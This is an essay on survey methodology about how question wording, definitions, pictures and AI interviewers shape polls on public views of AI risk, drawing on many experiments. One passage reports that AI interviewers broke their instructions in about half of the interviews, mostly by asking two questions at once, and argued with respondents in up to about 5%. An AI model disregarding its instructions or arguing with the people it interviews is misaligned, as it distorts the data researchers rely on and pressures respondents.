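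A bigger problem is that the follow-up didn't reproduce the result it was meant to explain. Ipsos found that 41% disagreed, while Second Raven found 20%. A different mix of the same two groups can't explain the gap, because only 39% disagreed even in the more negative group. Something else must have differed, perhaps the answer options, the sample or the date. Second Raven also didn't ask its respondents Pew's question, so it has no direct evidence of what people weigh when they answer it.

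### Which AI, and whose interests

Second Raven's main result concerns whose interests people weigh, although its headline is about what they think "AI" means. Two people can both picture ChatGPT but answer different questions, because one considers his own emails and the other considers the job market. Defining AI would not bring their answers closer together, but adding "for you personally" or "for society" to the question probably would.

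Eom and colleagues provide better evidence on this point. In October 2025 they gave all respondents a single definition of AI, then asked each of them how risky AI would be for society, for the average American and for themselves. They asked similar questions about benefits, and about the risks of generative AI, which they defined separately. The table shows the share who chose one of the top two ratings on a five-point scale.

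| | For society | For the average American | For you personally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks of AI | 48.6% | 34.7% | 24.1% |
| Risks of generative AI | 40.3% | 32.0% | 23.1% |
| Benefits of AI | 25.5% | 22.7% | 25.3% |

Twice as many people saw a high risk for society as saw one for themselves. Everyone answered all three questions, so the difference can't come from worried people choosing the one about society, as they may have done in Second Raven's interviews. The benefits row barely changes across the questions, so asking about society led people to see more risk without making AI seem less useful.

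Risk ratings also depended more on whether people were considering society or themselves than on whether they were rating AI in general or generative AI. People rated AI's risk more than 24 points lower for themselves than for society, while they rated the risk to society about 8 points lower for generative AI than for AI in general. But these two kinds of AI overlap heavily, and comparing less similar kinds, such as a chatbot and a machine that outperforms people at everything, might produce a larger gap.

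The Ipsos survey shows the same pattern for work. Among Americans with a job, 33% expected AI to make their own job better and 16% expected AI to make it worse. For the job market as a whole, 20% of Americans expected things to get better and 43% expected them to get worse.

Someone could reasonably give different ratings for AI's risk to society and its risk to themselves. If AI put one worker in ten out of a job, that would be a serious risk for society and a modest one for most individuals. The Wisconsin figures may somewhat exaggerate the difference, since people who rate themselves, the average American and society in the same survey may feel that they ought to distinguish between them. The word "society" may also bring other kinds of AI to mind, such as surveillance systems or weapons, in which case the ratings would differ partly because people were rating different things, not only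 because the stakes differ. A split-ballot experiment could address the first problem by asking each respondent only one version of the question. To address the second, the pollster would also have to ask what kind of AI people had in mind.

### AI interviewers

Second Raven recommends improving polls with AI-assisted interviews like the ones it used. These are attractive because a human interviewer can't have a long conversation with every member of a national sample. The chief worry is that the conversation itself will change what people say.

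*An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys* (Austin, Hohe and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,243 Americans in December 2024, using questions about immigration and tariffs rather than AI. The researchers randomly assigned people to five versions of a survey. One group answered only multiple-choice questions. A second group also explained each answer in response to a fixed prompt, "Why do you hold this position on this issue?" A third answered the multiple-choice questions and then discussed their reasons with an AI interviewer, a fourth had the discussion first, and a fifth had only the discussion. The researchers could then compare the first four groups' multiple-choice answers with their answers to the same questions at the end of the survey.

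People wrote more than twice as many words with the AI interviewer as with the fixed prompt, and gave on average 0.75 more reasons for their views on immigration and 0.63 more for their views on tariffs. They were about as satisfied as people who had no AI interview, even though the survey took them longer. The computing cost was less than a cent per interview.

Talking to the AI also changed some people's answers. Those who discussed immigration before answering were more supportive of letting undocumented immigrants stay, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, but discussing tariffs had no such effect. People who answered first and then talked to the AI were more likely than the multiple-choice group to have changed their answer by the end of the survey, by 13 percentage points for immigration and 8 for tariffs. Their answers also became slightly more extreme. The fixed prompt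 had partly similar effects, so some of the change may come from having to give reasons.

Second Raven asked its multiple-choice question first, so the interview can't have affected the 50% who agreed, but it could well have affected the 36% who considered society. The firm put people in that group if they raised at least some effects on society, so each additional reason gave a person another chance to qualify. The figure would probably have been higher with a longer or more persistent interview and lower with a single fixed question. Austin and colleagues also found that people gave some reasons more often when the interview came first and others more often when it came second.

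How a firm counts the reasons people give can also change which ones appear most common. Austin and colleagues first had a language model summarize the interviews and estimate how common each reason was. Among people who wanted to let undocumented immigrants stay, the model rated concern for families as more common than the condition that immigrants have no criminal record. When the researchers had it label each comment individually, 49% of these people had mentioned criminal records and only 14% had mentioned families or similar humanitarian concerns. The individual labels were much more reliable, with four clear mistakes in a sample of 300. Second Raven doesn't explain how it sorted its interviews.

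AI interviewers also break their instructions. In the experiment, they did so in about half of the interviews, nearly always by asking two questions at once, and only a little over 60% of respondents answered both parts. If an interviewer asks in one message about AI's effects on a person's own life and on society, someone who replies only about their own life will seem never to have thought about society. More serious lapses were rare, and the AI argued with respondents in at most about 5% of interviews.

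Using an AI interviewer is a further problem in polls *about* AI, because the interviewer is an example of what people are being asked about. Second Raven's respondents were talking to a generative AI system when they tried to remember what they had pictured a moment earlier, which may be one reason so many of them said generative AI. People who dislike AI may also refuse to talk to it. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, lists the role of antipathy towards AI as an open question. Those who do take part seem content. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), respondents knew the interviewer was a machine and still rated it above the midpoint for friendliness, clarity and impartiality. But typed and spoken interviews produced different styles of answer, so the choice of format could also affect a count of what people mention.

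In April 2026, YouGov used an AI interviewer to ask 1,263 people in the UK about AI. YouGov warns that these people don't represent the country because they chose to talk to an AI interviewer. Among them, 53% mentioned AI's usefulness for everyday tasks and 26% mentioned catastrophic risks and other large-scale harm. The opening question asked them to imagine addressing the leaders of the world's biggest AI companies, which may have led them to raise larger issues than they would have thought of when ticking a box about products and services.

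## Experiments that change only the word

Austin and colleagues' trial of AI interviewers suggests that asking people what they were picturing can change what they say. A split-ballot experiment avoids this problem. Researchers ask random groups the same question, using a different name for the technology in each group, and compare the answers.

*From "AI" to probabilistic automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) cites Emily Tucker, executive director of the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law. In 2022 Tucker said she intended to stop using the terms "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "machine learning" because they might lead people to assume the technology is more capable than it is.

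Survey researchers have been less careful. Dreksler and colleagues found polls that ask about algorithms, robots, automation or digital technologies as well as AI, and say it is unclear whether the public treats these as comparable. Sometimes the names vary within a single survey. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) draws on a 2023 survey of 1,099 US adults with questions about "robots/AIs", "AI systems", "LLMs" (large language models) and "chatbots", and argues that mixing these names makes the research more robust. But if one question is about chatbots and the next about robots, nobody can tell whether a difference in the answers comes from the questions or the names. Mixing the names would make the research more robust if each question rotated through all of them.

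### Ten names for a machine that makes decisions

The most thorough test of whether the name matters concerns systems that make decisions about people, such as which worker gets which task. In the first of two experiments in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer and colleagues (2022) gave 397 participants one of ten names for the system, including "algorithm", "computer program" and "robot", with about 40 people per name. The name changed how people perceived the system's properties, such as its complexity, but had no detectable effect on how they compared the system with humans on 13 tasks.

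People may rely on a name mainly when they have little else to go on. The name is all they have when they rate the complexity of an unspecified system, but they can think about the task itself when they judge whether a machine would do it better than a person. The experiment could also have missed small effects on the task ratings. With 397 people and ten names, it would usually have detected an effect that explained 4% of the variation in the answers, but could easily have missed one that explained 1%.

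The second experiment was based on a well-known study by Min Kyung Lee, who had asked people to judge decisions made by either a human manager or an algorithm. Lee found that people trusted the two about equally when the decision was about assigning work. Langer and colleagues repeated the comparison with 622 people, using several names for the machine. The name affected how fair people thought the decision was and how much they trusted it, but not their ratings of procedural justice, which concern how the decision is reached. For work assignment, people trusted the human and the machine about equally only when the machine was called a "computer program" or a "robot".

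This complicates summaries of research on "trust in AI", since a finding about algorithms may not carry over to the same system under another name. But the evidence about particular names is weak, because each combination of name and task had only 40 to 48 people. If the true gap in trust were 0.4 standard deviations under every name, a study with groups of that size would detect it a little less than half the time, so some names would show a gap and others wouldn't, purely by chance. The overall effect of the name on trust is better evidence that names matter than the list of names for which Lee's result held.

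An earlier experiment, *Effect of wordings on public perception toward Artificial Intelligence* (Ragot, Martin and Michaud-Redon, 2020), collected words related to AI in a study of 705 people, then tested with 552 people how those words affected anxiety about AI. People viewed computers more positively than "robots" and "new technologies". The published account is a one-page abstract that gives no effect sizes and doesn't report where the term "AI" itself ranked. The finding also fits poorly with the rerun of Lee's study, where "computer program" and "robot" got similar responses. People might well be uneasy about robots in general and still trust one to assign shifts, so there may be no fixed ranking of names from reassuring to frightening.

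### Trust in police and companies that use AI

*Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Social Trust in American Institutions* (Collins and Jones, 2023) tested the effect of saying that an institution uses AI, rather than the effect of calling AI by another name. The researchers asked Americans how much they trusted the people in charge of an institution to do what is best for society. For example, some people rated police precincts, and others rated police precincts "that use Artificial Intelligence systems". Each survey contained a single question, and the researchers collected 18,758 responses between July 2020 and April 2021. The table gives average trust on a scale from 1 to 7 for the two institutions that they paired with every tool.

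| The institution uses | Police precincts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| no tool mentioned | 4.53 | 3.76 |
| AI systems | 3.73 | 3.34 |
| machine learning algorithms | 3.98 | 3.47 |
| smartphone apps | 4.32 | 3.53 |
| implicit bias training | 4.02 | 3.29 |
| mindfulness training | 4.50 | 3.90 |

The 0.8-point drop in trust for police who use AI is not an effect of wording alone, because respondents are judging something different from police in general. The drop may reflect a real opinion about how police would use AI. Mentioning AI also doesn't always reduce trust the most. Companies lost slightly more trust when implicit bias training was mentioned instead. Hospitals that use AI lost about a third of a point, while government agencies that use it gained a fifth of a point.

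The comparison between "AI" and "machine learning" comes closest to changing only the name, since machine learning is the method behind most current AI. Trust was lower with "AI" by 0.25 points for police and 0.13 for companies. Collins and Jones report no direct test of these gaps. If the answers had a standard deviation of about 2 points, which is plausible on a seven-point scale, the gap for police would probably not be due to chance, but the gap for companies could easily be.

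Collins and Jones take the similar results for the two terms as a sign that their questions work, since machine learning is a kind of AI. Their reasoning assumes respondents knew that it is. In a 2017 survey, only 9% of the British public had heard of "machine learning". Americans may have been better informed by 2020, but some of them were probably just wary of a technical phrase they didn't recognize.

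### "AI", "robots" and careful management

Changing the word had almost no effect in the experiment closest to an ordinary poll. *General attitudes toward AI*, a chapter of Zhang and Dafoe's (2019) report on a survey of 2,000 US adults, used a statement from the Eurobarometer, the European Union's opinion survey: "Robots and artificial intelligence are technologies that require careful management." Zhang and Dafoe randomly gave each respondent a version about "AI", "AI and robots" or "robots". Across the three versions, 82% agreed, 6% disagreed and 12% didn't know.

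On a scale from −2 ("totally disagree") to 2 ("totally agree"), average agreement was 1.49 for "AI", 1.46 for "AI and robots" and 1.40 for "robots". Appendix C of the report gives a *p*-value of 0.146 for these differences, meaning that if the wording had no effect, chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 15% of the time. The share who answered "don't know" was also similar across the three wordings, ranging from 10% to 13%.

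In a second experiment in the same survey, Zhang and Dafoe asked people which of ten applications use "artificial intelligence (AI)", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics". Each person saw only one of the four terms, without a definition. The term affected the answers for nine of the ten applications, even after a correction for running ten tests.

Among people who saw "AI", 63% said that virtual assistants such as Siri use it and 56% said the same of driverless cars, but fewer than half did for Google Search, Google Translate or film recommendations. Compared with people who saw "AI", those who saw "automation" ticked about one more application on average, and those who saw "robotics" ticked half an application fewer. Social robots, which are machines that interact with people, were an exception, with similar shares associating them with AI (64%) and robotics (62%).

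The test statistics in the appendix imply that the term people saw explained only about 8% of the variation in answers about industrial robots, 5% for Google Search and 1% for driverless cars. The rest came from differences between people who had seen the same term, which fits YouGov's later finding that people disagreed about what counts as AI.

Dreksler and colleagues conflate the two experiments. In their review, they report that people gave similar answers about which applications use the technology whether the term was "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots", and suggest that these words refer to broadly overlapping concepts. But Zhang and Dafoe used those three terms only for the statement about careful management. Their question about applications used a different set of terms, and the answers did depend on which term people saw.

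### Why the answer about management hardly moved

The simplest explanation is that the meaning didn't change much either. The result for nine applications can't show that "AI" and "robots" brought different things to mind, because the statement about management never used "automation" or "machine learning". The two words probably did bring different things to mind for many people, since "AI" makes some think of Siri and "robots" is more likely to suggest a machine with a body. But even a large change in what people pictured might have barely affected their answers to this statement.

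One reason is that nearly everyone agreed with it. Leaving out those who didn't know, 93% of Americans agreed, the same share as in the European Union, and in every EU country at least 75% of all respondents agreed. Agreement this high leaves little room for referents to matter. Suppose half of respondents picture a computer program and half a robot. For 93% to agree overall, agreement can't be below 86% in either half, so the halves can differ by at most 14 points. If a change of word then moved 30% of respondents from one picture to the other, the topline would change by at most

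0.3 × 14 ≈ 4 points,

and by only 1.5 points if the halves differed by 5. The margin of error for a comparison between two versions of the statement was about 3 points. In the earlier invented example, where the halves differed by 54 points, it took a shift of only 20% of respondents to change the topline by 11.

People also agreed so widely because the statement is vague. "Careful management" could mean safety checks on factory robots, a ban on autonomous weapons, or a company spending its software budget sensibly. An enthusiast who wants AI developed well can agree as readily as someone who fears it will escape human control. Agreement is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous people think the technology is, whichever technology they have in mind. These two people would answer differently if asked whether AI will do more harm than good, so answers to that question are more likely to change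 when respondents have a different technology in mind.

Lack of statistical power is a weaker explanation. Zhang and Dafoe showed each version of the statement to about 670 people, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.14 points in average agreement, or roughly a sixth of a standard deviation. Langer and colleagues had about 40 people per name, so they could reliably detect a difference between two particular names only if it was nearly four times as large. Zhang and Dafoe's survey would almost certainly have detected an effect of that size.

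A small effect is still possible. Average agreement was 0.09 points lower for "robots" than for "AI", with a 95% confidence interval from 0.19 lower to 0.01 higher. A drop of 0.09 is equivalent to nine in every hundred people moving from "totally agree" to "tend to agree", and the interval allows for as many as nineteen. In their chapter, Zhang and Dafoe fairly describe the differences as "minor" and "statistically indistinguishable from zero", but the appendix's conclusion that changing the term "does not change responses" is too strong.

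Some respondents may not have noticed the word. Even among those asked about "robotics", only 68% ticked industrial robots, although the item's name includes the word "robots". Zhang and Dafoe found that people who finished the survey unusually fast or slowly were more likely to miss such items. People who don't notice whether a statement is about AI or robots can't react to the difference, so inattention makes any effect of wording look smaller. If a quarter of respondents had skimmed past the word, a difference of 0.12 points among the rest would have appeared as 0.09 in the full sample.

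Wording probably had no clear effect on answers about careful management mainly because the statement was vague and nearly everyone agreed with it. The same survey, with groups of only about 500 people, easily detected effects of wording on the question about applications. The result for careful management is therefore weak evidence that wording doesn't matter in other polls. Answers to Pew's question about the risks of AI for society were much more divided, which leaves far more room for the result to shift if people picture something different. Zhang and Dafoe also compared support for developing AI with support for high-level machine intelligence, but that comparison changes the technology as well as the name.

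### Since ChatGPT

All of these experiments predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Zhang and Dafoe's survey dates from 2018, and Langer and colleagues first posted their results in August 2021. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have directly repeated their comparisons of different terms.

People may well associate "AI" less with robots now than they did in 2018, when social robots were about as closely tied to "AI" as to "robotics". Pew found that by February 2026, far more Americans thought first of chatbots than of robots when asked about AI. Replacing "AI" with "robots" today would probably change what people picture more than it would have in 2018. It is harder to guess whether they would rate the risk higher or lower.

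The closest recent experiment varied how AI was described while keeping its name the same. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave Americans seven or eight pages to read about either large language models or recommendation systems. Half of these readers got a version that described the systems in human terms, where they read that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do". The others got the same content in plainer terms, and read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group, with 97 people in the final sample, read alarming articles about the dangers of AI. Everyone answered questions about AI before and after reading, and the researchers kept the 815 people who passed a reading test.

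The human-like language made little or no difference. When results for the two technologies were combined, the evidence favored no effect on 12 of 13 measures, including worry about losing control of AI and views of its impact on society, and was inconclusive on whether people think AI will match human teachers. According to Hou and colleagues, the earlier experiment by Inie and colleagues also found that human-like wording did not affect people's trust in an AI system.

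After reading the alarming articles, people saw AI's impact on society as more negative, and the data were about 147,000 times more probable if views had shifted than if they hadn't. People also became less confident in safety testing, but this evidence is weaker, partly because the questions about testing differed before and after the reading. Even these articles had no clear effect on worry about losing control, though with 97 people a moderate effect could have gone undetected.

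The name "AI" may matter much more in a one-sentence poll question than it did here, because Hou and colleagues told people at length which technology they were reading about. The two versions of each text therefore referred to the same technology and differed only in framing. Hou and colleagues also excluded anyone who failed the reading test, so their readers were unusually attentive.

Pollsters could easily test the effect of the word by randomly assigning each respondent to rate the risks to society of "AI", "chatbots" or "robots", then asking what they had pictured. For a question that divides people about evenly, each group would need roughly 1,500 people to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points between any two.

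## Experiments that change the kind of AI described

Replacing "AI" with "robots" still leaves respondents to decide which machine to picture. Researchers can influence what they picture more directly by describing a particular AI, varying its features at random, and then asking about AI in general. If answers depend on the machine respondents have in mind, they should change with the description.

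*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that varied the kind of AI described to 2,702 Americans recruited through Prolific. The experiments were preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. They wanted to separate autonomy (the capacity to govern oneself) from sentience (the capacity to sense and feel), two ideas that stories about AI tend to combine.

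### A machine that acts alone and a machine that feels

All participants read about Corion, an invented "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations and finds and summarizes information. In the first experiment, 129 people read that Corion was autonomous and 125 read that it was not. The autonomous Corion could turn itself on at any time, and did so when a breeze cooled the room. It then dropped its calculations to read about wind and heat. The other Corion could never turn itself on and stayed off until someone needed another calculation. Everyone then read about a workday when Corion was blamed for a mistake and had to work overtime.

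People who read the autonomous version of the description gave Corion's autonomy an average rating of 75 out of 100, compared with 12 among those who read the other version. Both groups also answered three questions about the harmfulness of AI in general, such as whether "robots/AIs" may harm future generations. Those who had read about the autonomous Corion rated the harm about half a point higher on average on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.28 standard deviations.

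The second experiment varied sentience instead. In one description, Corion felt "intense pleasure" at the breeze, and in the other it felt nothing. Reading about the sentient Corion raised perceived harm by 0.32 standard deviations, so sentience at first seemed to alarm readers about as much as autonomy did. But these readers also rated Corion as 1.64 standard deviations more autonomous, although the descriptions differed only in sentience.

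In the last two experiments, everyone therefore read about both qualities, with Corion described as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. The fourth experiment repeated the third with about twice as many people and without the labels "autonomy" and "sentience", in case the words had affected the answers. The table gives the effects in standard deviations. Those for the third and fourth experiments are converted from the published test statistics.

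| Experiment | People | Autonomy: perceived harm | Sentience: perceived harm | Autonomy: support for bans | Sentience: support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | +0.28 | not varied | no clear effect | not varied |
| 2 | 256 | not varied | +0.32 | not varied | +0.30 |
| 3 | 741 | +0.24 | no clear effect | no clear effect | −0.15 |
| 4 | 1,451 | +0.11 | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect |

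Autonomy raised perceived harm slightly every time. The three estimates average about 0.17 when weighted by sample size, and in the largest experiment autonomy explained only 0.3% of the variation in answers. Sentience made no clear difference to perceived harm once people had separate information about autonomy. The sentient Corion in the second experiment probably worried people because they assumed a machine with feelings would also act on its own. Pauketat and colleagues lean toward this explanation, though they note that the third experiment took place after ChatGPT's release, when news coverage of AI had changed.

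If they are right, a pollster who asks about "conscious AI" may get answers about uncontrolled AI. People fill in what a description leaves out, so even a detailed question doesn't completely determine which kind of AI they have in mind.

Pauketat and colleagues also averaged the effects across all their outcomes and found a larger effect for sentience (0.90 standard deviations) than for autonomy (0.70). These averages include people's ratings of Corion's mind, where the effects were very large, so they are a poor guide to how sentience or autonomy affects answers about risk.

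### Why support for bans didn't follow

Describing AI as autonomous had no detectable effect on support for banning advanced AI, although people who saw more harm in AI tended to support bans (correlations between 0.45 and 0.58). Even if seeing more harm leads people to support bans, a description that raises perceived harm by 0.17 standard deviations should raise that support by only about half as much. The largest experiment would probably have missed an effect that small.

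The proposed bans also had little to do with Corion. One concerned "AI-enhanced humans" and the other the development of sentient AI, so a person alarmed by an assistant that turns itself on had no obvious reason to support either. Pauketat and colleagues cite an earlier study in which describing a robot as autonomous did increase support for halting robotics research, a policy that would have applied to the robot described. The safest conclusion is that autonomy didn't change support for these particular bans. Sentience raised support in one experiment, lowered it in the next and had no effect in the last, which looks more like chance than a real effect.

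It is harder to say why a large change in how people saw Corion had only a small effect on their answers about AI. When the questions turned to "robots/AIs", they may have stopped thinking about Corion and thought of ChatGPT or the Terminator instead. Or they may have kept Corion in mind but not found it very frightening, since it used its freedom only to read about the weather. Pauketat and colleagues don't report what people were picturing when they answered.

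The experiments also had no group that read nothing about Corion, so the difference in perceived harm could mean that the autonomous version alarmed people or that the helpless version reassured them. A pollster would want to know which happened, and how far people's usual picture of AI is from each version. Only a comparison with people who read neither description can show this.

### Siri, the Terminator and a sentence of text

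A picture can suggest a kind of AI without making any claim about it. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested pictures on a national sample of 1,936 US adults in March 2020. The study randomly showed people an Amazon smart speaker with the Siri logo, two personal robots, menacing machines from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films, or no picture. They also saw a sentence about how AI can improve lives, a sentence about how it "could spell the end of humanity", both sentences, or neither. They then said how much they supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it. The researchers combined these answers into a score from 0 (least favorable to AI) to 4.

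The pictures made no clear difference on their own. Each was shown to at least 450 people, enough to usually detect a difference of about 0.16 points between two pictures. Average support was slightly higher with the hopeful sentence (2.59) than with the frightening one (2.41), though neither differed clearly from the 2.50 among people who read no such sentence.

Pictures did matter in combination with text. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who saw Siri and the smart speaker with the hopeful sentence, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who saw the film machines with the frightening one. This gap of about half a point probably overstates the effect, because it compares the highest and lowest of sixteen groups. With about 120 people in each group, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.3 points. But the overall test for combined effects gave a *p*-value of 0.01, and the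 highest and lowest groups were the ones you would expect, so the result is unlikely to be pure chance.

Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people didn't know what to conclude from a picture until a sentence suggested how to interpret it. Alternatively, people may have used the picture to work out which kind of AI the sentence was about. A warning about the end of humanity is easier to take seriously next to a picture of the Terminator than next to one of a kitchen speaker. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

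The film pictures did not lower support for AI by themselves, which suggests that reminding people of the Terminator is not enough to turn them against AI. This is mildly reassuring for pollsters. But people can recognize the Terminator as fiction and still have their phones in mind when they answer questions about AI. Someone who thinks of the Terminator unprompted may take it much more seriously than someone who has just seen it in a study.

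Text can also change both people's opinion of AI and their picture of it. Hou and colleagues found that humanlike language had little or no effect on people's views. They also asked participants to describe a conversation between a person and a chatbot before and after reading. People who read the alarming articles described the chatbot in more humanlike terms the second time, and they also came to see AI's impact on society as more negative. The articles may have made them imagine a more humanlike machine and judge it harshly, or may have only frightened them and given them more vivid words.

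### The same people on AI and high-level machine intelligence

Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey asked the same 2,000 Americans about two kinds of AI. The chapter *General attitudes toward AI* reports that 41% supported developing AI in general and 22% opposed it. For machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person, the chapter *High-level machine intelligence* reports that 31% supported development and 27% opposed it. The main expert surveys use a stricter definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), in which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

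On a five-point scale, average support was 0.24 points lower for high-level machine intelligence than for AI, with a margin of error of 0.04. Everyone answered both questions, so the drop can't come from a difference between two groups of people, and it shows that many respondents did not treat "AI" and "high-level machine intelligence" as the same thing. The correlation between the two answers was 0.61, which suggests a general attitude to the technology, though many people could still feel differently about the two.

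This 10-point gap limits how far changes in what respondents mean by "AI" could distort a poll on support. Suppose 30% of respondents switched from thinking about the AI in the first question to thinking about the machines in the second. If support among them fell by the average 10 points, overall support would fall by 0.3 × 10 = 3 points.

Some of the 0.24-point drop may come from other differences between the questions. Before rating AI, people read a definition and five examples of what it already does, drawn at random from a list of 14 that included translation and disease diagnosis. These examples may have made AI more appealing. The description of high-level machine intelligence included no such benefits, and it compared machines with human workers, which could easily bring job losses to mind.

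Support for development also differs from perceived risk. Thirty-four percent of respondents expected high-level machine intelligence to be harmful on balance in the long run, including 12% who thought it could be extremely bad, possibly causing human extinction. The survey's closest question about AI in general covered harmful consequences within ten years, which respondents rated among the less likely and less damaging of 15 global risks. The question about high-level machine intelligence described a more powerful technology but also covered a much longer period, so comparing the two results can't show how much the kind of AI matters.

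### Clarifying a question or changing someone's mind

Each description in these experiments could have changed the answers both by clarifying which AI the question was about and by persuading people to think differently about that AI. In the topline formula, clarification changes how many people have each referent in mind (*w_k*), and persuasion changes how worried each group is (*p_k*).

The two can produce identical results. In the earlier invented poll, split evenly between people thinking of a chatbot (30% of whom rated the risk high) and people thinking of a future machine (84%), the topline was 57%. Suppose a definition leads 80% to think of the chatbot, without changing what anyone believes about either technology. The topline becomes

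0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 84 ≈ 41%.

Now suppose that a different definition leaves the referents alone but reassures everybody, so that the share who rate the risk high falls to 20% for the chatbot and 62% for the future machine. The topline is then

0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 62 = 41%.

In both cases the definition lowers the topline by 16 points. A pollster who saw only the toplines might conclude that the original respondents had misunderstood "AI", but in the second case reading the definition made them less worried. The first case doesn't prove a misunderstanding either, because someone who correctly took "AI" to include future machines would also answer differently if a definition restricted the question to chatbots.

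Definitions that advocates recommend to communicators are particularly likely to persuade. FrameWorks Institute recommends the pattern-finding definition from its pilot survey, plus a statement that AI isn't conscious the way humans are. One reason is that this helps correct the idea that AI is an intelligent being that poses an existential threat. In the institute's focus groups and interviews, people who had argued that AI might one day take over seemed reassured to read that it has no consciousness.

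That may be a good way to start a conversation about biased data, which is the institute's aim, but it would be a bad way to start a poll on whether AI threatens humanity with extinction. A machine could be dangerous without being conscious, and in Pauketat and colleagues' experiments, autonomy was the main factor that raised perceived harm. A later toolkit, FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), recommends a similar definition because it "counters myths about consciousness or autonomy". Yet some AI systems do act with a degree of autonomy. Pauketat and colleagues give the example of agents that operate a web browser.

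Researchers' own definitions can be just as loaded. Before showing any pictures, Bingaman and colleagues told all participants that AI is sometimes described as "computers being able to think for themselves", nearly the opposite of what FrameWorks Institute wants people to believe. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), a series of US surveys, defined robots and AIs as "intelligent entities" but large language models as "algorithms". In 2023, respondents rated AIs at 67 out of 100 for thinking analytically and 37 for having feelings, while a separate sample rated language models at 58 and 32. People may really believe that language models have less of a mind than other AIs, but they had read definitions that suggested this answer.

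A neutral definition would specify what a question covers without commenting on how capable, conscious or dangerous AI is. Gallup's list of common uses and products comes closer to neutral than a theory of what AI really is would. The list may still sway respondents slightly, because describing AI through handy tools presents it favorably.

### The missing test

No published experiment appears to have randomly varied whether people read a neutral definition of AI before being asked how risky AI is. None appears to have randomly varied whether people were asked about the risks of current AI or future AI, either.

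An online experiment by the FrameWorks Institute comes closest to the first. In 2022, the institute randomly assigned 1,557 US adults to read one of six messages about AI or no message. Two messages simply defined AI, and one of these definitions included the point that AI lacks humanlike awareness. People then answered questions about bias, regulation and whether AI can think, but none about its overall risk. The institute has not published figures comparing these two definitions with no message. It reports only that a definition alone didn't seem enough to make people understand that AI can be biased.

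More often, researchers give everyone the same explanation. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026), a survey of 200 Americans, began with definitions and pictures of chatbots and robots to create "shared reference points". A Swiss survey gave a short explanation of "AI" before its questions. This may well give respondents a more similar idea of AI, but without a comparison group, researchers can't tell how much the explanation changed the answers, or why.

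The closest thing to a test comparing current and future AI is a question about jobs in Zhang and Dafoe's survey. They asked whether AI would create or destroy more jobs, and randomly assigned respondents to a version that specified 10, 20 or 50 years, or no period. According to *Appendix C*, the groups' average answers differed by no more than 0.15 points, which could easily be due to chance. About a quarter of respondents in each group said they didn't know.

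Changing the date is a weak way to change which AI respondents imagine, however, because people can picture the same machine in 10 years as in 50. The median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 54% chance of existing within ten years, so many may have pictured very advanced machines whichever period they saw. Describing the technology would work better than giving a date.

To test whether a definition of AI clarifies the question or persuades respondents, a pollster could randomly assign people to read no definition, a neutral definition of current AI, or a neutral definition of future AI. Everyone would rate the risks of "AI", say what they had been picturing, and then separately rate the risks of chatbots and of future machines that outperform people at everything. A definition that only clarifies should change the ratings of "AI" but not those of chatbots or the future machines,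 while one that persuades should change those too.

The separation wouldn't be perfect. People like to seem consistent, so their rating of "AI" could influence the ratings that follow. A definition could also change how they imagine a future machine. Asking another random part of the sample about the named technologies first would help measure the influence of the "AI" rating on later ones.

Two existing data sets could give a partial answer sooner. Before asking about support for AI, Zhang and Dafoe showed each respondent five examples chosen at random from 14 uses, so about 714 people saw each use. They don't report in their chapter whether the examples affected support, but Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Appendix A*, link to their public data and code. If the data record who saw which examples, anyone could check whether people who read about, say, disease diagnosis supported AI more than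 people who didn't.

Hou and colleagues have also released their data. They randomly assigned 337 of the readers in their final sample to articles about large language models and 381 to articles about recommendation systems, all chosen to be neutral about AI. Their analysis doesn't test whether the technology people read about changed their views of AI's impact on society. A comparison of groups this size would probably detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, slightly larger than the average effect of Corion's autonomy on perceived harm.

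## Comparing age groups and comparing years

The groups in a split-ballot experiment are alike, on average, except for the wording they read. Pollsters cannot randomly assign people an age or a survey year, so comparisons between age groups or years rely on *measurement invariance*, the condition that a question works the same way in both groups. The condition may fail if young people take "AI" to mean a chatbot while older people take it to mean a film robot, or if the public's understanding of the word changes within a few months.

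### What has to be equal

The usual model treats an answer as the product of an attitude that nobody can observe directly:

*x* = *τ_g* + *λ_g* × *η* + error.

Here *x* is the numerical answer of a person in group *g*, and *η* (eta) is how worried that person really is. The intercept *τ_g* (tau) is the expected answer from someone in the group with zero worry. The loading *λ_g* (lambda) is how much the expected answer rises with each extra unit of worry. The error covers everything else that affects the answer, such as a careless click. A question is invariant if *τ* and *λ* are the same in both groups.

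Suppose *λ* is 1 for everyone, but *τ* is 2 for younger people and 2.5 for older people. A younger and an older person who are equally worried will then answer half a point apart, and a pollster will report an age gap in worry that doesn't exist. This could happen if older people think of film robots, or if they use the top of the scale more freely.

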